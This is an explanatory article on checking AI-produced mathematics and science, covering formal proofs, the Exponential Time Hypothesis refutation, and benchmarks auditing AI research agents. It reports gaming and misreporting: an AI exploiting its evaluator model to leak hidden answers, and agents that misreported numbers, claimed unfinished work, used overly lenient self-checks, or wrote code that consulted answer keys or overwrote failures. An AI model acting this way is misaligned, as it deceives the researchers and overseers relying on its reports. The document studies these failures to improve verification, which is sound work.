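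Rounding errors are another weakness. Computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits. For a problem that depends on where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. Another option is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every step so the true value always lies between them.

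A rigorous score is usually slightly worse than an estimate. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid object that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of its best object at 1.84. When they counted only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move, the volume was at least 1.81. That is still above the 1.77 they estimated for the better of two earlier designs.

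The search can use approximations if someone then proves that the result holds exactly. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found room for 593 equal spheres around a central one, beating the previous record of 592. The computed arrangement had overlaps adding up to less than about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

Language models are especially easy to exploit as evaluators. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden function by questioning an inexpensive model that had been given the function. The model was told to answer simple questions without revealing it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that made the model reveal it anyway, and its best programs then competed on how fast they could do this. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" prevented this, although many of its answers were still wrong.

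An unexpected result can also mean that the researchers made a mistake. On a question about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve could not rule out some values that Georgiev and colleagues had thought impossible. They checked their reasoning and found that they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must sum to zero. They turned the corrected values into two new conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

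### What a proof assistant guarantees

Exact scoring can confirm a construction for each case it tests, but many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal on those grids but unreliable on others.

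Covering every case requires a proof. For one family of geometric sets, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction by testing it on many prime numbers. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then produced a proof and a formula for the sets' size. Georgiev and colleagues compared the formula with computed sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof for three dimensions into Lean.

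Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. People and AI systems can use any method to find a proof. Lean then turns it into a sequence of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, and independently written kernels guard against a bug in any one of them. The number of failed attempts before a proof passes doesn't affect its soundness.

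The method now works on proofs too long for any human referee to check. Anthropic describes a proof from August 2026, written with its model Claude, that contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean. It relies on only three standard axioms and passed two independent checkers.

However, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement "there is a natural number n such that n − 1 = n" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a proof of it because 0 − 1 = 0. The proof is valid, since the statement is true under Lean's definition of subtraction.

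The same convention could make a useful theorem worthless. Suppose someone defines a program's error as its estimate minus the true value, using natural numbers. Every underestimate then has an error of 0, so there would be a valid proof that a program that always answers 0 never makes an error.

Extra axioms cause similar trouble. *P versus NP* is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The code repository *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that they cannot, with two added axioms that it describes as classical results with published proofs. Arthanari's *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (2026) presents a proof that they can. They cannot both be right, and the question remains open. If the kernel accepts both files, at least one must contain a false axiom or a statement that does not mean what its title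 suggests.

A formal proof can be sound but prove less than people expect. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to a mathematician quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the company Logical Intelligence translated the solution into Lean within a week. But the solution used a deep theorem of number theory, and the Lean version proved only that this theorem implies the result. Readers still had to rely on the ordinary literature for the theorem itself.

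Headlines can also introduce errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that anyone can now check the company's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow, but that the published result is narrower than the one OpenAI had announced.

People therefore still have to read the statements, but this can be manageable. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that includes a file listing its twelve main results, with the location of each formal statement and the axioms it uses. A reader who wants to check the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

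### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the most important AI-written proofs so far concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula combines conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", each involving at most three variables. The problem is to decide whether some way of setting the n variables to true or false meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Much faster algorithms were known, but they all still took exponential time.

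In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) precisely: there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) · L^O(1), where n is the number of variables, L is the length of the formula, and L^O(1) allows for any polynomial in L. If c were 0.1, for example, the worst-case time of any such algorithm would at least roughly double with every ten extra variables.

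The hypothesis is false. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation on 26 October 2026, with a machine-checked Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the running time is 2^O(n · log log n / √log n). As n grows, log log n / √log n approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

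The Lean proof settled whether the argument was valid, but people still had to confirm that its final statement was the negation of ETH. A careless translation could change the order of a few words and say "for every n, there is a fast algorithm for formulas with n variables", and the kernel would accept a proof of it. This weaker statement is trivially true, because for any fixed n there are finitely many different formulas, and a program could store all the answers in a table. A real refutation needs algorithms that each work for all n.

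ETH can be carefully defined in more than one way. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that refuting the original ETH requires a possibly different algorithm for each c. Refuting another version is harder, because it requires a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's algorithm refutes both versions, since its running time meets the requirement for every c.

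Within days, researchers posted simpler proofs, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). People can follow a simpler proof in ordinary mathematical language and so confirm the result without relying on the formal statement, though it adds little certainty about steps that a kernel has already checked.

Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, had assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results can survive in a weaker form, assuming that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithm does not contradict this assumption, because its exponent is only slightly smaller than n.

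The refutation does not make every related problem easier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that it speeds up problems that translate into 3-SAT without growing much, such as finding a small set of points that touches every edge of a network. If the chosen points must also form a connected set, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, which makes the new exponent about n · √log n · log log n. This is worse than n.

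Other consequences needed their own proofs. One concerns cluster editing, the problem of splitting a network into separate, fully connected groups with at most k changes. Researchers had used ETH to rule out algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) notes that the refutation only reopened the question, then proves that such an algorithm exists.

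A correct theorem can also be useless for a practical decision. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* studied how large a problem must be before algorithms of this type overtake the best earlier ones. In its simplified model, which keeps only the largest terms, they gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. This result is therefore no reason to replace a working 3-SAT program or stop trusting a cipher.

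### Proofs in ordinary language

Many AI-written proofs have no formal version. Georgiev and colleagues could use AlphaProof only when a proof was fairly simple and Lean's mathematical library already contained what it needed. Their proof in four dimensions involved elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand.

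Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, uses an AI judge for this kind of work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes one component that writes a proof in ordinary language and a second that reads it and sends it back for revision if it finds flaws. In February 2026, mathematicians held the First Proof challenge, with ten research problems kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Aletheia solved six within the allotted week, the best result of any entrant.

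This is strong evidence that Aletheia can solve research problems, but weak evidence about its verifier. To judge the verifier, one would need to know how many wrong proofs it passed and how many correct ones it rejected. A system could solve six problems with a poor verifier if its first drafts were usually right. Because the generator revises each proof until the verifier accepts it, an error the verifier cannot detect will survive every revision, whereas Lean's kernel rejects any invalid step.

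Unlike a kernel, an ordinary-language verifier can detect that an argument answers a different question from the one asked. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects automated checking to need both methods. People still check important informal proofs. According to noze, OpenAI privately sent its solution to the Erdős problem to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper.

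### Why experiments have no kernel

Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking a research agent's output in eight tiers. Formal verifiers come first, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, with models' opinions at the bottom. A formal verifier can only check what follows from given premises, so it cannot check every hypothesis. For example, researchers cannot derive whether a drug slows a disease from axioms. They have to measure it, and the result depends on who took part, what else differed between the groups and whether the instruments worked.

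Measurements are also less conclusive than proofs. The proof about ETH will still hold if Google's workloads change, but the scheduling rule may stop saving 0.7%. Physical checks are also slow. Google DeepMind notes that AlphaEvolve's best candidates for a new catalyst are only leads until someone makes and measures them, and that cells need time to grow even in an automated laboratory.

Formal logic can still find contradictions within a theory and work out what it predicts. Adam, the robot scientist, did this with its model of yeast. A kernel could have checked every step from that model to Adam's growth predictions for strains lacking the gene YIL033C and found no mistake. But the model contained no protein kinases, and the gene encodes part of one.

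## Into the Unknown: comparing papers with the record of the work

A checker can compare a paper with the code and execution logs behind it, though no program can prove that an experiment's conclusion is true. In *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark released in October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of integrity check to 135 papers by AI agents, and 114 failed.

### Fifteen open research problems

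The problems came from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed an unpublished follow-up that would be worth publishing if done well. The papers cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning, and every follow-up needs only a computer. Some require a method that beats an existing one. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

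Nobody has solved these problems, so a grader has no reference answer. Lee and colleagues instead asked the scientists what a good follow-up must do and turned their answers into lists of specific questions. An AI model drafted the tasks and questions, and the scientists made 112 edits. The questions cover three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper truthfully describes the work. For example, every number in it must trace to an entry in the logs.
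- Completeness: the agent has submitted all the required files.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

The agents were told all these conditions in advance. They also received the original paper with its code and data, internet access and unlimited time. When an agent stopped, the software relaunched it, up to five times, to review and improve its submission. The relaunches ended early if the agent judged its work complete.

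GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine agents in the benchmark, also served as the AI judge. It graded every submission four times, and a submission passed a question only if at least three of the four runs agreed. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, about 80% of the major weaknesses that its questions covered, and 69% of the criticisms of scientific quality. These figures measure how well the judge catches faults that experts notice, but not how often it reports faults they would dismiss. The scientists were also not asked to compare the papers with the logs, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the integrity verdicts.

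### Results under all-or-nothing grading

None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. Among the 114 that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded results as if a program had computed them.

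| Agent | Passed integrity, all questions | Passed integrity, at least 90% of questions | Average share of integrity questions passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
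| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The headline figures use strict grading, in which a submission fails if it fails any of its roughly 18 integrity questions. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, it would pass all 18 only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). At 98% it would pass them all 70% of the time, and at 65% less than once in 2,000 attempts. A modest difference in the pass rate per question can therefore become a large difference in the pass rate for whole submissions. Real failures tend to occur together, which is why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than 15%.

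Strictness does not explain most of the failures, though. The 90% threshold allows one mistake in 18 questions and raises the number of passing submissions from 21 to 31, so 104 still fail. The six agents with no passes failed at least a third of the integrity questions on average.

All-or-nothing grading matters more for the other two conditions. Only one submission was complete, and 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments. Some of these omissions have little to do with the science. On one materials problem, an agent found that reference data the task was supposed to supply were missing, and the rules forbade generating new data. No submission met every part of a scientist's standard, but the judge found that 83 missed the scientific targets and did not fault the other 52 on that point.

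### A checker that copied the wrong list

The agents tested their own work many times before submitting it, but such a test can pass when experiments are missing, as in one run by Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four families of kernels (mathematical functions used in the quantum algorithm) at two settings, 6 and 7. The program it wrote to start the experiments listed these families only at setting 7, so four planned experiments were never scheduled.

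Next, the agent wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of expected experiments from the launcher instead of the plan, so it didn't detect that the launcher had left out four planned experiments. It found results for all 41 listed experiments and reported "41/41". In later reviews, the agent relied on that report without comparing the list with the plan.

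Other self-checks were also too narrow. Claude Opus 4.8 had to run a method on four test problems with each of two hardware layouts. Its checker listed all eight combinations but tested only the four for the second layout, and the agent then reported that all eight had passed. It had skipped the runs for two of the four untested combinations, arguing that the results must equal ones it already had. The argument may be correct, but the task required the runs. Claude Fable 5 wrote a test that compared one quantity with the published value but only printed a second. The output showed "PASS" beside a count of 120 operations, although the published count was 352.

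Lee and colleagues call this behaviour lenient self-verification, in which the agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite contrary evidence. They looked for it in 64 trajectories, each the full record of an agent's work on one problem. An AI model drafted the findings, and three of the researchers reviewed each one. They agreed at once on 156 of 192 labels and settled the other 36 by discussion. They found lenient self-verification in 58 of the 64. In 34, the agent recognised an unmet requirement but reported it as a limitation or carried on instead of fixing it, and in 21 it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

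The first figure, 58 of 64, counts trajectories with at least one lenient check. A trajectory can contain thousands of steps and many checks, and several of the 58 also include checks that found real errors, which the agent then fixed. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) instead describes the figure as 58 of 64 "self-assessments", which would mean that about 90% of the agents' checks were too forgiving.

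The sample is also not fully representative. The published list of 64 trajectories contains none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that passed the largest share of integrity questions. All six trajectories without lenient self-verification came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 trajectories in the sample.

### Misattributed or invented numbers

News reports often describe failures like these as fabrication, but an agent can also report a real number as the result of the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to find out which happens more often. They first went through the judge's 540 gradings of the 135 submissions. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those about tracing numbers, and only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In typical faults, a paper reported 400 rounds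 of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random starts when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, such as chosen thresholds, and traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as a different quantity, and they could not find a source for the remaining six. After correcting for how they had picked the sample, they found that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but stood for a different quantity.

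For example, one agent gave 0.045 as the error of its method, but in its files that value was the standard deviation of a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its own method. The six numbers without a source may not have been invented either, since an agent might have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

These findings rule out the simple automated test of searching the agent's files for each reported number. Such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many values that almost any number matches one. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed numbers by seven units in the last digit, for instance from 0.8749 to 0.8756, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files.

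The same test works as a null model for the four-in-five figure and makes it less convincing. If an agent had invented a number, the value would probably occur in its files by coincidence, and the labelling rules would then count it as misattributed. For example, one "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The better evidence for misattribution is that most matches were closely related to the claim, such as the same measure for another method, and only a few were unrelated like this one. Misattribution is therefore probably common, but its exact share is uncertain.

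The figure also covers only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It leaves out whole numbers, such as a false count of random starts, and claims in words that an experiment was run. So it does not contradict the finding that 68 papers claimed work the agent had not completed.

### Tracing a number to its source

A better check has to establish provenance, by connecting the number to the particular result it describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program for this that uses no language model. It looks for matching values in the result files, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each match. If C is the set of words around the number and E the set of words in the label and file path, the score is

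|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose eight words surround a number, the label has four, and three words appear in both. Together they contain nine different words, so the score is 3/(√9 × √8), or about 0.35. The program requires at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with ten slightly altered values and certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than all of them.

In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files had two matches, and the better one was 0.87487 with the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scored 0.38, higher than any altered value scored, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human labels agreed with the program in both cases.

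The word score catches most of the misattributions that the test detects. The altered values guard against coincidental matches, reducing the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Overall, the program certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, it was right on 27 of 29. They labelled the numbers themselves, but without seeing the program's results, and two of them agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

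The program achieves this accuracy by certifying only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper. Of the 126 labelled numbers it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would reject 80 sound numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones. The program can miss a sound number when a sentence reports several results, because words irrelevant to that number lower its score. It can also miss one when a vague label gives it little to match. A failed check is a reason for a person to look at the number, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

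A language model can help decide which numbers to check first. Given the same passages and possible sources, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. On data not used for tuning, they were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 full submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other agents. It certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although the AI judge had rated that agent's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. This may be because the judge had only two or three questions per submission about tracing numbers and checked only the main results. Nobody has labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm that.

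### A different judge

Since GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, its verdicts could reflect its own biases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

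Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by agents with openly available models. The program that traces numbers, which uses no model, also ranked the two OpenAI agents first. GPT-6 Astra's success is therefore probably not only a result of favouring its own papers. Compared with the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 submissions this could be chance.

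Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, because the second judge graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. In a separate test on 52 submissions, Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. When one failed question is enough to fail a submission, a single changed answer can turn a pass into a failure.

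A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate, and no human settled the questions on which the two judges disagreed. The total of 114 failures is therefore specific to this judge and grading rule. One way to measure a judge's accuracy is to give it papers with known errors, as *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) does.

### Traceable but wrong

A paper can pass an integrity check and still be wrong. In a study of noise in a quantum algorithm, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program that calculated the average error in an angle, counting errors in one direction as positive and in the other as negative. As the noise increased, the errors scattered in both directions and cancelled out, so the graph showed almost no error even when the noise was severe. The agent noticed this and switched to a measure that ignores direction. If it had not, every point on the graph would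 have matched the logs and the code, but the conclusion would have been false. Re-running the code, the main check in the experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), would have produced the same flat line.

A paper's text can also be wrong when its numbers are right. In the introduction to another of its papers, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a measure of uncertainty would help people design experiments, but its results showed that the measure was uninformative. The agent found the contradiction on a late reading, after its automated checks had passed.

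The check also depends on the files, and the agent under test writes most of them. If an agent put an invented value with a suitable label in a results file, the tracing program would accept it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination detector had the same weakness, because it relied on markers the agent could remove.

Within these limits, an integrity check can show that an agent did the work it describes and reported the recorded results. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 papers, but only one of those was complete, and none met the standard of the scientist who proposed the problem.

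## A Society of AI Scientists: replication by re-running code

A checker who has a study's code and data can repeat the work instead of only reading the record of it. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released on 19 November 2026, describes a research community in which AI agents checked one another's studies this way. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work, and one laboratory founded a journal.

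According to Maier, the experiment began in one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People chose the hardware, budgets and topics but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. Most experiments trained or examined downloadable language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for other agents to repeat the work.

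Every study came with code and data. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036* that the public archive also includes the reviews and chat logs.

### Recalculating from saved files

Some agents audited finished studies by recalculating the main findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is strong evidence that those papers reported their outputs correctly, which many papers in *Into the Unknown* did not do.

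Recalculating results from saved outputs repeats only the last step of a study. If a training run had a fault, the saved outputs already reflect it. Re-running the whole study can also expose an output file that no run produced.

The agents found some mistakes without an audit. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own work before publishing it. They made 32 corrections in all, many within hours of announcing a result.

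### What the editor found in the code

The *Journal of Agent Research* opened in the final week and handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. When the referee panel ran out of credit, the journal's editor agent instead read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code in each didn't match the claims. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third had a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

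The editor caught these faults by comparing what the code did with what the paper claimed. Rerunning the three programs would probably have produced the same impressive results, because none of the faults stopped the programs from running.

The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the study. Re-running the same code would have given about 91.7% again, so the agent had to change the experiment to find out how much of the result depended on the leak.

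### Criticism in words and in scripts

The journal's ordinary referees read only the text of a paper. In a test Maier describes, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An objection was only 1.1 times as likely when the draft was flawed. If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 52%.

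The referees raised the same objection to the corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. The editor wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Disclosing a weakness does not remove it, but it lets readers allow for it, and the referees' objections did not reflect that difference. All 21 configurations of text-only judges that the researchers tried also failed a more basic sanity check against text with its words scrambled.

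The referees' criticisms became much more informative when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data that came with the studies.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Criticisms that the referees labeled major were more than twice as likely as the others to overturn a conclusion. But an author who addressed only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion, and would have worked on 79 that did not.

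These scripts tested the robustness of results by analysing the same data differently, not by re-executing the studies. The 77 criticisms may not mean that 77 papers are wrong, because several may concern the same study, a script can contain a mistake, and a borderline result may change by chance under a reasonable alternative analysis. Still, when the data are public, an agent can test an objection instead of arguing about it.

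### What a second run repeats

A second run of the same code repeats any design error in it. The table shows which faults each procedure would normally expose, assuming the second run uses the same random seeds and any new data are free of the original problem.

| Fault | Recalculate from saved outputs | Re-run the same code and data | New code, same data | Same code, new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
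| The paper misreports a saved result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| No run produced the output file | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The script overwrites failures | No | No | Yes | No |
| The data contain leaked answers | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| The test questions happened to suit the method | No | No | No | Yes |

New code and new data expose different faults, so a study that passes one test can still fail the other.

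Human research has had the same problem. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) recall a 2010 economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff that linked public debt above 90% of GDP to sharply lower growth and became central to debates about austerity. Recalculating the original spreadsheet would have given the same result. A later replication found a spreadsheet error, omitted data and an unusual way of weighting countries, and correcting these substantially weakened the result.

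Kubota and colleagues built a system that writes new code instead of running the original. A language model reads a paper and the description of its dataset, writes an analysis program and runs it. The model then scores how closely the results match the published table, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the model gets a report of the differences and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Kubota and colleagues used this system to reproduce key results of a well-known sociology paper. A mismatch can also be useful, because it may reveal a choice the original researchers never reported, such as how they treated missing answers.

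But the repeated attempts make a match weaker evidence. The model revises the code to match the published numbers, so the final program may contain whatever choices reproduce them, including mistaken ones. A match on the first attempt, before the model has received any report of differences, is better evidence than one on the twentieth. Someone should also read the final code, since it may show that the published result depends on an unreasonable choice.

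The new code should also come from a programmer who is unlikely to make the same mistake. In the agent society, many agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so a second agent could misread a method the same way as the first. Kubota and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brodeur and coauthors that compared human teams, teams with AI assistance and teams led by AI. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding errors in code and data, especially when the code ran but handled the data in a conceptually wrong way. Current models are much stronger, but re-running the same code repeats errors of this kind.

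### When no effect is found

After negative results began to earn the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the 936 studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit reduces the pressure to report only successes, but it also makes it important to interpret null results correctly, meaning those where the test found no statistically significant effect. Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated them as proof that no effect existed.

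Suppose a change to a model raises its accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

A real gain of 5 points is about one standard error, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about 82% of the time. If the agent measured a gain of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −7.5 to +11.5 points, which is compatible with no effect or with a gain of 5 or 10 points.

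To support a claim of no effect, the agent would have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 2 points, each version would need at least 4,600 questions. Re-running the code cannot help, because the same 200 questions give the same wide interval.

Some of the agents' findings were unrelated to models, such as a "collapse" of self-improvement that was actually a plot of thousands of rate-limit errors. A server returns these errors when it refuses requests because too many have arrived. An auditor who recalculated the result from the saved files would have obtained the same graph. A new run might have produced a different graph if the server was less busy, but it would have failed in the same way if the code still sent requests too quickly. The simplest check is to count failed requests separately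 from wrong answers.

Overclaiming was common even where the numbers were right. The agents' journal flagged it in about three-quarters of submissions.

### Re-running human papers

Human papers provide a low baseline for the agents' record. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used AI agents to audit the 168 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had chosen for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims. More than a third of the papers had no public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and the median paper had only 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced.

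The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. 机器之心 counts these out of all 105 papers, whereas 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts them out of the 92 with at least five checkable claims. The eight are 8% or 9% of the papers, depending on which total is right. 程 also describes the other 58 of the 92 as impossible to reproduce, meaning only that the agents reproduced 40% or less of each paper's claims.

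Some of the claims that were not reproduced had never been fully tested. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or had lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. For papers with at least three checkable claims, it was 42%. These figures would fit a paper with ten claims, of which three were reproduced, three had no completed experiment and four did not match. Its score would be 30% of all the claims, but 43% of those that the agents tested.

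The reported causes are similarly mixed. Missing files, incomplete instructions and broken dependencies (other software that the code needs) prevent a test or make it unreliable, but they don't show that the result is wrong. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Other problems concerned the results themselves. One paper promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code contained neither that judge nor any script to produce the table, which leaves the scores without evidence. Neither 机器之心 nor 程 gives a count for each cause, so the share of wrong results remains unclear.

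Cost is another obstacle. SAI estimated that fully re-running one of these papers would cost a median of $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive. The agent society avoided this problem by working mostly with small models. Its perfect audit record is not comparable with SAI's 28% to 30%, because its auditors recalculated results from saved files while SAI tried to repeat whole experiments.

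A larger and cheaper effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), ran from 15 July to 2 August. It invited people to have a coding agent reproduce any paper from the conference and publish a log of the attempt, which an automated judge checked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and accepted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%.

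Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. For each of those papers, at least one team must have reached the wrong verdict or tested a different version of the experiment. Hugging Face gave the first 750 eligible participants $20 each in computing credit, so many attempts may have used smaller experiments than the original, and a failed attempt does not show that the paper is wrong.

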